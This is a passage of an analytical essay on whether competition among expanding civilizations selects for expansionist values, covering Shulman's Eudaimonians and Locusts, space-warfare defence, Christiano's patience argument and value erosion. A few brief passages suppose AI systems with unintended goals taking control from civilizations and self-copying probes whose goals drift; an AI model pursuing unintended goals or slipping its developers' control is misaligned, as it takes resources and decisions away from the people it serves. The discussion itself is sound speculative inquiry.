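The number of hard steps is a weak point in the theory. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) notes that Brandon Carter, who devised the hard-steps model, concluded that at most one or two steps were hard. With two steps, the puzzle would be weaker but would remain unless most planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the theory in tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, but notes that astronomers could test the theory by searching distant galaxies.

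The assumption that expanding civilizations are visible may be more vulnerable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of the theory but doubts that such civilizations must be easy to see. Hanson and colleagues allow for this. If alien territory looks only slightly different from empty space, the empty sky is not evidence of how fast civilizations expand, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders.

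### Selection between civilizations

Other writers have argued that selection among civilizations favours restraint. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their home systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their weapons before settling the galaxy. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers the possibility that cosmic selection wipes out species that advertise themselves. Such selection would favour hiding more than staying small, since a civilization could expand discreetly, and something must be able to reach the conspicuous ones to destroy them.

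Even if such filters made most civilizations peaceful, the peaceful ones might hold little of the universe. Suppose 10,000 civilizations stay in their home systems for every one that expands. On the low estimate above, the one that expands would still end up with 100,000 galaxies. Sagan and Newman's argument therefore has to hold almost without exception, as they recognised when they wrote that the adaptation must apply to every state and every individual.

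Among the civilizations that do expand, selection is weaker than the size of their territories suggests. Hanson and colleagues assume that all of them expand at the same speed, so their model has no competition between values that lead to faster or slower expansion. If speeds did differ, a civilization that expanded 10% faster than another for the same length of time would fill 33% more space. If the two kinds were equally common, the faster kind would hold about 57% of their combined territory. This advantage does not compound over generations, because civilizations do not found new civilizations that compete again. Luck also has a large effect, since the civilizations that start earliest tend to end up with the most territory.

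Within one civilization, by contrast, the race in the example runs for about 350 generations every 100,000 years. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also distinguishes selection within civilizations from selection between them. It argues that the civilizations that control the most resources will tend to hold the values that most favour expansion. For instance, an agent that wants to spread for its own sake should claim more resources than one that worries about polluting space. According to the post, most selection should happen within civilizations, unless one of them permanently fixes its values before the race begins, which leaves only the weaker selection between civilizations.

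The post calls the thesis trivially true but leaves open how strong the effect is. Advanced AI might speed up selection, and competition might end the present freedom to hold values that give no competitive advantage. The effect would be weaker under the strategy-stealing assumption, and Shulman has argued that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives would expand nearly as readily as agents that care only about expanding.

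The models do not fully support the author's suggestion that the most powerful civilizations will care little about suffering or about what is morally true. Civilizations fall behind in the race when something slows their expansion, so the inference needs evidence that concern for suffering does this. A colony that studied every system for native life before launching its seeds would lose ground, but one that cared just as much and acted only after its seeds had left would lose almost none.

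One commenter on the post says concern for suffering would be a lasting handicap if the only route to the most advanced technology required creating minds that suffer. Civilizations that refused to create them would fall behind those that did not mind the suffering or accepted it for the sake of expansion. If several routes led to the same technology, the civilizations that refused could choose another and keep their values.

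Another commenter thinks selection is extremely weak between civilizations and fairly weak within them. The commenter notes that in our own civilization, the people competing to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically so. The author replies that a race for space has not started yet, so its effects would hardly be visible. A third reader points out that AI could undo earlier selection. If many civilizations lose control to AI systems with unintended goals, the goals that reach space may have little connection with the values that evolution and culture had favoured.

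## Whether space strengthens or weakens the selection

A race through space can favour expansionist values only while colonists are free to act on their own values and unclaimed territory remains. Distance gives colonists that freedom, but it may also protect slower settlers from conquest. The expansion of the universe also limits how much territory anyone can reach.

### Colonies beyond the reach of law

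In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), the philosopher Torres gives the example of a planet 20.4 light years away. An order sent from Earth in 2018 would arrive in 2038. A ship leaving the same year at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive in about 2100, and Earth would hear of it in about 2120.

Torres expects colonies to grow apart as their inhabitants adapt to different environments, modify their bodies and minds, and develop their own politics and religions. This divergence would produce the variation that selection acts on. It could also undo the effects of selection, since the descendants of the colonists most eager to expand may lose interest in doing so.

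Settlers who leave first may not arrive first. Over 100 light years, a ship at 60% of the speed of light beats one at 50% even if it leaves 33 years later. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that over a billion light years, going faster by a billionth of the speed of light makes up for leaving a year later. If two groups with mature technology start at the same time and know each other's plans, the richer one reaches every target first, because it can send equally heavy probes at higher speed. The race would then mostly extend the distribution of wealth at launch. A poorer group's best chance may be to leave early and in secret.

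Stopping to gather resources can also help a group reach a target first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years by the same route. If it first spends between 7 and 40 years harvesting nearby systems, it can arrive before the richer group, after 214 years at best. The richer group loses the target through impatience, since it could also have harvested first.

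### A ban on leaving

Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, predicts a great ideological conflict over whether to allow expansion at all. He expects a strong world government to emerge over the coming centuries and to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this, so the government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond the distance it could control.

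One lasting failure would defeat the ban, because the escapees' descendants could fill the space everyone else had left empty. If the chance of an escape were 1% per century, someone would probably escape within 10,000 years. To have an even chance of preventing any escape for a million years, the government would have to keep the risk below 0.007% per century.

A ban on colonization that eventually failed might make selection stronger than it would be with no ban. The first colonists would be the people who most wanted to expand and cared least about the law, and everyone beyond the border would inherit their outlook.

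### The Hobbesian argument

In *Dark skies*, Deudney (2020) argues that humanity spread over several planets would form an anarchy of states highly prone to total war. Settlers who could move asteroids could also aim them at planets, with millions of times the destructive potential of all nuclear weapons. He wants humanity to give up large-scale expansion into space.

Deudney's work inspired Torres, who extends the argument to other star systems. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a government fight over resources, safety and reputation. Even peaceful neighbours may arm themselves, because neither can tell whether the other's weapons are for defence. A government can stop this on Earth, but none could act in time across light years. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, since a victim might not know which of its many neighbours had attacked. If this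 is right, selection would favour whoever armed and struck first, including groups that did not want more territory.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that interstellar plunder makes little sense, because defenders have better information and shorter supply lines and can destroy whatever the attackers came to take, while billions of other stars have no defenders. Ćirković also doubts that anyone could build the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres imagines. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as is contained in the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. He adds that people will also modify themselves and grow apart on Earth, where enemies can reach one another much more easily.

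The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar point in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing, and notes that Torres's argument may show only that war is possible. The objection from distance is strong for colonies around different stars but much weaker within the solar system, where the asteroids Deudney discusses are a threat. Within the solar system, though, a government could still act in time.

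Ćirković expects postbiological minds to lose the drives that natural selection gave animals, including the urge to fill every available niche. But he also predicts that an AI that wanted as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted paperclips, and would spread its own values throughout the universe. The second prediction restates the selection thesis, and it assumes that the paperclip maker would not start by building spaceships too.

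### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman questioned that assumption in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding into an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive, because they could also expand at full speed and wait to create happy lives until there was nothing left to claim.

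The Eudaimonians' probes would need instructions for what to do at the end. A self-copying probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a vast technical library, so the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data. If data storage makes up a thousandth of the probe's mass, the instructions add a trillionth to the total. If this slows the probe by a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years, or less than four light days. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more.

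In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. If the Eudaimonians started 10 light years ahead, the Locusts would overtake them after 10 trillion light years. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light years, measured in today's distances, for a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. A probe launched at half that speed would get only about 4 billion light years if it never stopped to accelerate again. Both groups would therefore run out of reachable galaxies long before such a small difference in speed could matter.

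Shulman's argument also requires the instructions to survive the journey. If a probe stores three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error, a majority vote gets the bit wrong about three times in a trillion. But as with AI agents, exact copying protects written goals, not goals that change through learning.

The number of generations also matters, because each one could corrupt the civilization's goals. In an earlier paper, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong showed that a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then repeat the process to settle the stars around it, so the whole expansion would take only a few generations. Crossing 10 billion light years in hops of 100 light years, as in the earlier example of Hanson's frontier model, would take 100 million generations.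 If each generation had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, a lineage of 100 million generations would have about a 10% chance of losing them, while a lineage of a few generations would have almost no chance.

In reply to Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that the Eudaimonians could keep a large share if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and waited, but said that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". The response was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This is a good answer if the builders can reliably give a probe the goals they intend.

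Another reader asked why anyone would include the instructions when a probe that only reproduced would be easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would take an enormous effort, and few people would support a plan to create Locusts. Backers would want something in return, such as scientific knowledge, protection against aliens or worlds they valued. His answer seems plausible for an open project with many supporters, but much less so for a small group escaping a ban.

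### How much colonists would burn for speed

The Eudaimonians could keep pace and still lose most of what they wanted if the race burned it all. Energy is the main cost of speed, and near the speed of light it rises steeply. Accelerating a probe of mass m to speed v takes at least

energy = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here c is the speed of light. The table ignores the expansion of the universe.

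| Speed, as a share of light speed | Matter converted to energy per kilogram of probe | Arrival after light over a billion light years | Extra volume reached, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 kg | 111 million years | |
| 99% | 6.1 kg | 10 million years | 33% |
| 99.9% | 21 kg | 1 million years | 2.8% |
| 99.99% | 70 kg | 100,000 years | 0.3% |

A civilization with no rivals would gain little from the last two rows. But if a rival wanted the same galaxy, arriving nine million years earlier could decide who got it.

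Physical limits may end this contest before it becomes ruinous. At about 99.7% of light speed, collisions with the thin gas between the stars would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron, though a long, narrow probe could go faster. Most probes must also carry fuel to stop, and at 99.5% of light speed even a perfect rocket would have to begin braking with a mass 20 times that of its payload.

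Sandberg calculates that the matter in one solar system is enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at 96% of the speed of light. He concludes that colonists would spend only a tiny part of the available resources on speed, with two exceptions. On a sufficiently dangerous route, the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. And if every rival already travels at the maximum speed, each extra probe adds another chance of winning.

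Participants in an online exchange in 2026 disagreed about how much such a lottery would consume. One side thought that a very small fraction of resources would buy nearly all the useful speed. The other replied that sending more colony ships and warships could still win territory, and offered a simple model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If one burns a and the other burns b, measured in galaxies, the first ends up with

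(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

Each of the two players does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy, so together they destroy half of the first galaxy to split the second. By the same reasoning, ten players who each owned a tenth of the first galaxy would destroy 90% of it. This result assumes that a player's chance of winning rises in proportion to what it burns. If extra ships hardly helped once everyone had reached the maximum speed, the players would burn much less.

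The model also shows how a Locust could gain from its values. It doesn't want to keep anything, so it burns its entire half. A rival that wants as much as possible left over does best by burning about 0.21 galaxies, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy. The Locust ends up with 0.71 galaxies and the rival with 0.59, a far larger advantage than one part in a trillion. The rival could match the Locust by burning its own entire half, but would then have only 0.5 galaxies.

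The advantage can grow only while there are more galaxies to compete for. Shulman points out that burning resources for speed helps most early, when a successful colony can still found many others. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the resources of the last systems they reached.

### Whether settlers can hold what they claim

Once empty territory runs out, selection can continue only if some owners can take resources from others. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) considers a war between two equally powerful civilizations, one occupying the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each has mature technology and commands the energy of its entire galaxy.

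A laser would give no warning, but an attacker in Andromeda would have to aim using old information. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the beam takes another 2.5 million to come back. Stars move predictably enough to hit despite the delay, but a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre a second just after sending out the light the attacker aimed by could be 17 light years from where the attacker expected.

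Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but they are slower than light. If the defenders saw the launch of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, they would have almost 280,000 years to prepare, and a small push would be enough to send it into empty space. Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then fight far from their own industry. Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared civilization would usually not be worth the resources it took. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own territory.

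Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, infers that each galaxy would keep belonging to whoever settled it first. A land grab lasting a few million years might then decide who controlled those galaxies for billions of years. On this view, selection is intense during the land grab and then nearly stops.

Safe borders would also let agents that copy a rival's strategy start spending on their own aims, which they could otherwise never do. If defence took a fifth of the resources that attack did, the Eudaimonians could devote 80% of their resources to happy lives and still hold off a rival with equal resources that spent everything on war. Weak defence, by contrast, would penalise patience. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰, but an owner who expected an invasion would risk losing them by waiting.

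An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, challenges several of Millidge's steps. Light spreads as it travels, so an infrared laser with a mirror 1,000 kilometres across would produce a spot about 29 million kilometres in radius at Andromeda's distance. Narrowing this to 300 kilometres would take a mirror or array of mirrors about two-thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a much larger figure. Black holes would make poor shields because their gravity focuses light on the region behind them. These errors mostly concern the laser, so correcting them makes attack harder.

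The critique also objects that deflecting a projectile would take far more than a nudge, and puts the energy at around 10²⁰ joules for a projectile of a million tonnes. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use less than a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

A more serious objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equally strong. If attacking takes five times the resources that defending does, an attacker with ten times the defender's resources can still win. Locusts that had saved everything might therefore threaten neighbours that had spent most of their wealth. Millidge also thinks the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring solar systems, where an attacker's information is only years or centuries old.

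A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, and inferred that leaving locust-like agents unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that the agents would take nothing if defence dominates and everything if it doesn't. But they would claim some territory before anyone else reached it. If they settled a tenth of the universe this way, they would keep it even if defence dominates, and the expected loss would rise to 28%. The expected loss would be smaller if there is a chance that such agents never exist.

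The same reader allowed for two complications. The most efficient large structures may be unable to dodge, in which case safety would mean giving up efficiency. Someone might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, ending selection there. The reader put the chance that this is feasible at about 40%, while Ćirković dismisses the underlying physics as pure speculation.

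### Aggressive civilizations that destroy themselves

If Sagan and Newman were right that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, selection would favour restraint just when a civilization develops the power to expand.

The argument that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves is most plausible while everyone lives on one planet, within reach of the same weapons. Suppose each independent settlement of an aggressive civilization has a 90% chance of destroying itself. With ten settlements, the chance that all of them perish is 35%. With 100, it is about 0.003%. To eliminate such a civilization, a disaster would have to strike before it spread or reach every settlement at once. Deudney and Torres think expansion makes disaster more likely, but even a long series of interplanetary wars might leave some aggressive settlers alive.

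A civilization might also be peaceful at home and still want to settle every empty star system. Sagan and Newman's filter would let it through, so the colonists who reached the frontier would be cooperative but no less expansionist.

### How the two main assumptions combine

The strength of selection depends mainly on how many generations of colonists the race lasts and whether they can hold what they settle.

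| | Settled territory is easy to hold | Settled territory is easy to seize |
|---|---|---|
| **A few long jumps** | Shares at launch largely persist | Little selection during settlement, then selection for values that help win wars |
| **Millions of short hops** | Strong selection at the frontier, which stops when the empty territory runs out | Selection at the frontier, followed by selection through war |

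Long jumps between galaxies look feasible and defence looks easy, so Shulman's conclusion is probably close to right at that scale. It could still be wrong if colonists had to use up most of their resources to win a galaxy, because the Locusts would give up nothing they valued by doing so.

The case for strong selection is better within a single galaxy, where colonists can travel in short hops and neighbours are close enough to threaten one another. Even there, selection is strong only if some colonists have values that keep making them faster and the others can't or won't copy them. A government that controlled the first launches could weaken selection considerably by sending probes that all had the same goals and could verify one another's copies.

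## Whether what humans value survives

Christiano argued in 2013 that strong selection would roughly favour good values, in which case it would do no harm. If far-sighted agents can all gather resources in the same way, whatever their aims, selection favours patience but no particular aim. He inferred that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present.

### Christiano's argument

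The inference rests on four premises.

1. People who care about the distant future gain influence, because they save and plan while others spend.
2. Most of what people want for themselves concerns the near future, so those wishes lose influence.
3. What people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic, or close to it.
4. People with different long-term aims will bargain with one another.

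Christiano guesses that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He also thinks altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they held only 1% of the resources. Selfish people may make the world pleasant for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure future minds enjoy their lives. This matters much less to someone who doesn't think a larger happy population is better.

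Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses an analogy with aircraft to support the view that altruists matter. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Very good futures may likewise be rare among the possibilities but still likely if enough people aim for them.

### Patient egoists

The theorem about patient savers supports the first premise, within the limits described earlier. But caring about the very distant future may bring little extra advantage. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, doubts that thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace corporations and rich people who plan shrewdly over shorter periods. A household that discounts at 0.1% a year cares almost nothing about what happens in 10,000 years. Yet its wealth grows only 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly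 than that of a household that doesn't discount at all, so the gap takes thousands of years to become decisive.

Tomasik points out that selfish people can also have long-term goals, since egoists who expect to live for billions of years have as much reason to plan for them as altruists do. Egoists also may not run out of things to want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that someone might collect galaxies like stamps, and adds that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. The second premise is therefore plausible for mortal people with modest wants, but weak for immortal people who always want more.

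### What people want for the distant future

Surveys and polls give conflicting impressions of how much people care about the future. Good Good Good's *New study* describes two surveys, covering 1,000 American adults in total, in which respondents cared substantially about future generations and underestimated how much other Americans did. Small polls in Hanson's *Who Cares About The Future?* suggest that people care a fair amount about what happens to their young relatives after their own death, but give less than about 1% of their concern to anything else that happens then. Wording had a large effect on the answers, with a median weight of 9.4% when the question named children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews, and 1.2% when it asked about a broader category that included them without naming them.

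How people use resources matters more here than what they say. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) note that people conserve some resources for the next generations but more for those alive now, and that nobody has explored whether this bias grows for more distant generations. Christiano observes that the way people think about the far future tends to produce praiseworthy answers. He treats those answers as real preferences, but selection would favor only people who save accordingly.

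Selection can also start from a small minority, so what the average person wants may not matter much. Several kinds of people already have long-term aims that are not straightforwardly altruistic.

**Dynasts** want their descendants to prosper. A family can keep a fortune for centuries without anyone caring about the distant future, as long as each generation cares enough about the next. Such a family would probably treat its own members well. But a thousand heirs could live in luxury on a tiny part of a galaxy, and their love for one another gives them no reason to use the rest for anyone else.

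Christiano worries less about nationalists. He argues that wanting one's own nation to flourish is only a modest distortion of wanting everyone to flourish, and that most people accept some demands of fairness. This is reasonable for a nationalist who wants his country to be happy, but it fails for one who wants it to dominate, because he counts other countries' gains as losses and has little to bargain over.

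Religious believers may want their present doctrine to last unchanged. Christiano expects people to prefer the values they would reach after reflection, but he admits that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. A church that treats doubt as a sin is unlikely to share that preference.

**AI agents** fall outside Christiano's evidence, which concerns what humans want. The tests of AI patience described earlier measured how models choose between money now and money later, which reveals little about what they would do with a galaxy's resources. A reader of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders select dogs for friendliness, and AI developers likewise decide which systems to build and release. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to treat their users well, but a developer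 who selects for friendliness today may never find out what a system wants for the distant future.

Another reader thinks developers could predict many of the unintended tastes that training produces, much as an evolved liking for sugar predicts a liking for artificial sweeteners. A third replies that nobody could have predicted poetry or monasticism from natural selection. If the third reader is right, AI agents could be patient and still have long-term aims that nobody expected.

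### Altruists and zealots who save equally

Suppose altruists start with 10% of all wealth, earn 5% a year and reinvest everything, while everyone else's wealth grows at 4.5%. The altruists hold half of all wealth after about 440 years and 99% after about 1,360. The same would be true of equally patient zealots in their place. If both groups are present, the ratio of their wealth stays constant, so the altruists' final share depends on how much of the two groups' combined wealth they held at the start.

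| Who holds the patient tenth of wealth | Altruists' share at the start | After 440 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists only | 10% | 50% | Nearly all |
| Altruists and zealots equally | 5% | 25% | Half |
| One part altruists, nine parts zealots | 1% | 5% | A tenth |
| Both equally, but altruists give away a tenth of their income | 5% | 3.6% | Almost nothing |

In the last row, the altruists give away a tenth of their income to help people now. This slows their growth to 4.5%, the same as the general population's, and the zealots outgrow both groups. The altruists who survive would be those who can bear to ignore present suffering. Tomasik similarly thinks that altruists who plan far ahead may stay competitive, but that much of today's altruism could disappear because it comes from emotions that bring no competitive advantage.

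Even a small final share for altruists could be worth a great deal. If value is proportional to the resources they control, and nobody uses the rest to do harm, a world in which they hold a tenth is at least a tenth as good as it could be. Christiano's guess of a tenfold loss would then be about right for the third row but far too optimistic for the fourth.

Tomasik's starting guess is that the balance of power between altruists and egoists will be roughly the same in the far future as it is among today's elites, which would leave altruism a minority value. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change in either direction, because clever people can easily devise convincing arguments for opposite conclusions.

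### Value erosion

The pessimistic view starts from trade-offs instead of patience. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for competition making people give up things they value. According to Dafoe (2022), this can happen whenever something valuable reduces performance in a high-stakes contest. He suggests that global economic competition may be eroding privacy and relative equality, among other values. He also mentions Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

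Dafoe cites Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* as an earlier discussion of this danger. The worry is that competition will eventually remove whatever gives no competitive advantage. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete.

One objection is that centuries of technological change and military rivalry have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that the invention of farming did not obviously improve people's lives. The industrial revolution did, perhaps because machines made human labour more productive and states needed educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces workers and rulers no longer need their citizens' support, competition may stop rewarding states that treat people well. This is a good reason not to assume that the trend of the last two centuries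 will continue, but it doesn't show that conditions must get worse, since citizens who own capital or keep control of their governments could still protect themselves.

Whether the damage is permanent depends partly on whether people's values change. A government that gives up privacy to keep pace with a rival may restore it when the rivalry ends, if somebody still wants it. Assadi points out that competition can also change what people want. If competition later stopped, the survivors would be free to choose their future, but competition would already have shaped the values guiding their choice.

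### What a locust world might keep

Carlsmith asks what would be left if selection constantly favoured agents that value power and growth for their own sake. He calls them locusts but regrets the word, because it implies they are pests. A world of such agents might contain nothing of value, or a lot of suffering, but he thinks some good things could survive because they are useful.

| What people value | Why it might survive | Why it might not |
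|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Agents have to build spacecraft, fight rivals and solve new problems | A simple self-spreading blight might be enough where there are no rivals |
| Consciousness | It may come with any mind that can model itself and the world | Unconscious workers might do the same work more cheaply |
| Pleasure | It may be part of getting what one wants | Fear might motivate workers just as well |
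| Beauty | Efficient designs are sometimes beautiful | Missiles and factories mostly aren't |
| Cooperation | It pays among agents that can return favours | Kindness to the weak brings nothing back |
| Variety | Rivals may keep changing, as species in an ecosystem do | One strategy might win everywhere |

Consciousness is the most important item on this list, because pleasure requires it and many people think nothing else has value without it. Carlsmith considers its survival an open question. Even if it survived, conscious lives might not be good. Tomasik thinks suffering plays an important part in rapid learning, which competition would reward. He would prefer a future without Darwinian competition, but he doesn't expect such a future to be free of suffering, since people might run detailed simulations of wild animals or use painful methods to train minds.

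Carlsmith worries that power and goodness may go together now but diverge under strong selection for power. Suppose there are a million possible mind designs, competitiveness and goodness both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The most competitive design will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in competitiveness but, on average, only about 2.4 above average in goodness, which is better than 99% of the designs but still far from the best. If the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, as Assadi thinks they may be, this shortfall could be a catastrophe even if life in such a world were pleasant. The result would be much worse if the correlation disappeared among the most competitive designs, as Carlsmith fears.

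### Hanson's case for letting values change

Hanson is much less worried. The blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. Hanson replies that competition has shaped life on Earth for four billion years. Brains have existed for at least half a billion years, and he thinks the lives of creatures with brains have been worth living on average. This is evidence that competition can produce minds that enjoy life. But those minds all evolved in living bodies on one planet, and competition between machines could favour very different ones.

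Hanson also asks which values people want to keep. Nobody expects their descendants to like the same songs. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, use sound less and gradually lose interest in music, while enjoying other arts. He doesn't find this terrible, and many people would probably agree. They might object if their descendants lost interest in all art or no longer enjoyed anything. Hanson expects continued competition to eventually make our descendants value reproduction directly, which is a much larger change than losing music.

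Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training does not let developers predict what an AI will want once it is powerful, and that its mind will probably contain little joy. Hanson objects that this argument would count against any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some readers answer that AI may change much faster. He replies that human culture also changes quickly, and that the number of events a mind experiences matters more than the number of years. His objection shows that change alone doesn't make a mind worthless, but not that any particular changed mind will be good, so people still have reason to examine what AI systems value.

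In his 2026 essay on good and evil, Hanson goes further and argues that trying to protect today's values from competition is a mistake. He says human groups invented moral norms to limit dangerous competition, but the strongest selection has usually happened where people broke or evaded those norms. Foragers became cleverer by forming secret alliances while pretending to serve the group. War shaped farming societies, whose religions came to support it, and capitalism has done most to shape industrial ones. A reader asks why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are adaptive. Hanson's account of foragers suggests that they are rare because people need allies who trust them to conspire successfully.

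Hanson thinks modern values are drifting too quickly to be worth protecting with a world government. He says anyone who wants to preserve something unusual about the present, such as open inquiry, should make it part of a culture that competes well. He suggests letting capitalism run most things, for example by having investors pay parents to raise children who will be profitable.

This plan protects open inquiry only if open inquiry doesn't slow a culture's growth overall. If it does, even slightly, an otherwise identical culture without it would eventually hold nearly everything. Markets don't solve this problem because, as Carlsmith told a questioner who expected competition to reward goodness, they serve people's preferences in proportion to their money.

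Hanson's *Neo Social Darwinism* advises anyone who wants to promote something after their death to work with selection instead of against it. Hanson admits that people who do so will find it hard to tell means from ends, and that evolving well will start to look like a goal in itself. Someone who adopted this plan in order to save open inquiry might therefore end up caring mainly about evolutionary success. A reader objects that moral truth, like physics, may not depend on how a culture discovers it. If so, a change in values doesn't show that the old ones are no longer worth defending.

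### The price of prevention

Preventing a locust world would take extraordinary control. Carlsmith lists possible limits on space settlement, reproduction, military power and technological progress. Whoever enforced them would have to foresee which new groups might become dangerous, and also stop selection within their own institutions. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

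Carlsmith warns that such control, which its supporters usually imagine being exercised wisely, might instead lead to totalitarian rule, or to a stagnant and uniform world in which incompetent rulers suppress anyone who might do better. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because it would have no rivals to fall behind if it stagnated and no outside world where its ruling elite could see a better way of life. Hanson adds that competition between large organisations has so far been the only reliable remedy for their decay.

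The case for restraint depends on how much value competition would destroy. Suppose successful restraint would preserve 90% of the future's potential value, and failed restraint would end in a tyranny that preserved 5%. If unrestrained competition would preserve 30%, restraint is worth trying if its chance of success is above 29%. If competition would preserve 80%, as one reader of Carlsmith's talk expected, the chance must be above 88%. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Hanson is about these numbers. Narrow restrictions, such as a ban on creating locusts, could lower the required chance of success because less value would be lost if they failed.

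Assadi adds that trying to stop value erosion may achieve nothing. People who fear it usually think that competition shapes history more than decisions do, and if they are right, a decision to stop it is less likely to work. Dafoe is a little more hopeful because value erosion is gradual, so governments may have time to notice it and cooperate. But a slow problem may also escape their attention until the new values are entrenched.

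### When values last and when they are lost

Three conditions would do most to preserve what humans value.

| Condition | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agents are mostly altruists | Altruists gain a growing share of resources | Zealots, dynasts or locusts gain it instead |
| Defence is cheap | Altruists can stop competing and use what they hold | Spending on anything except war invites conquest |
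| Copies keep their goals | Resources saved for altruistic ends still serve them later | Resources drift to other aims, including growth for its own sake |

Faithful copying and defence that takes few resources would protect bad values as well as good ones. A zealot could keep galaxies serving the zealot's beliefs for as long as an altruist could keep happy worlds, like those of Shulman's Eudaimonians, safe from attack. Assadi suggests that operators might reset an AI system to an earlier state if its goals drift. Somebody would still have to decide which earlier goals were worth restoring.

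It therefore matters when competition stops. In the example where patient people start with 10% of the wealth, stopping competition after 440 years instead of immediately would raise their permanent share from 10% to 50%. Whether that would be good depends on whether they are altruists or zealots. Waiting longer would also give people more time to reflect before their values became permanent, but it would give competition more time to change those values.
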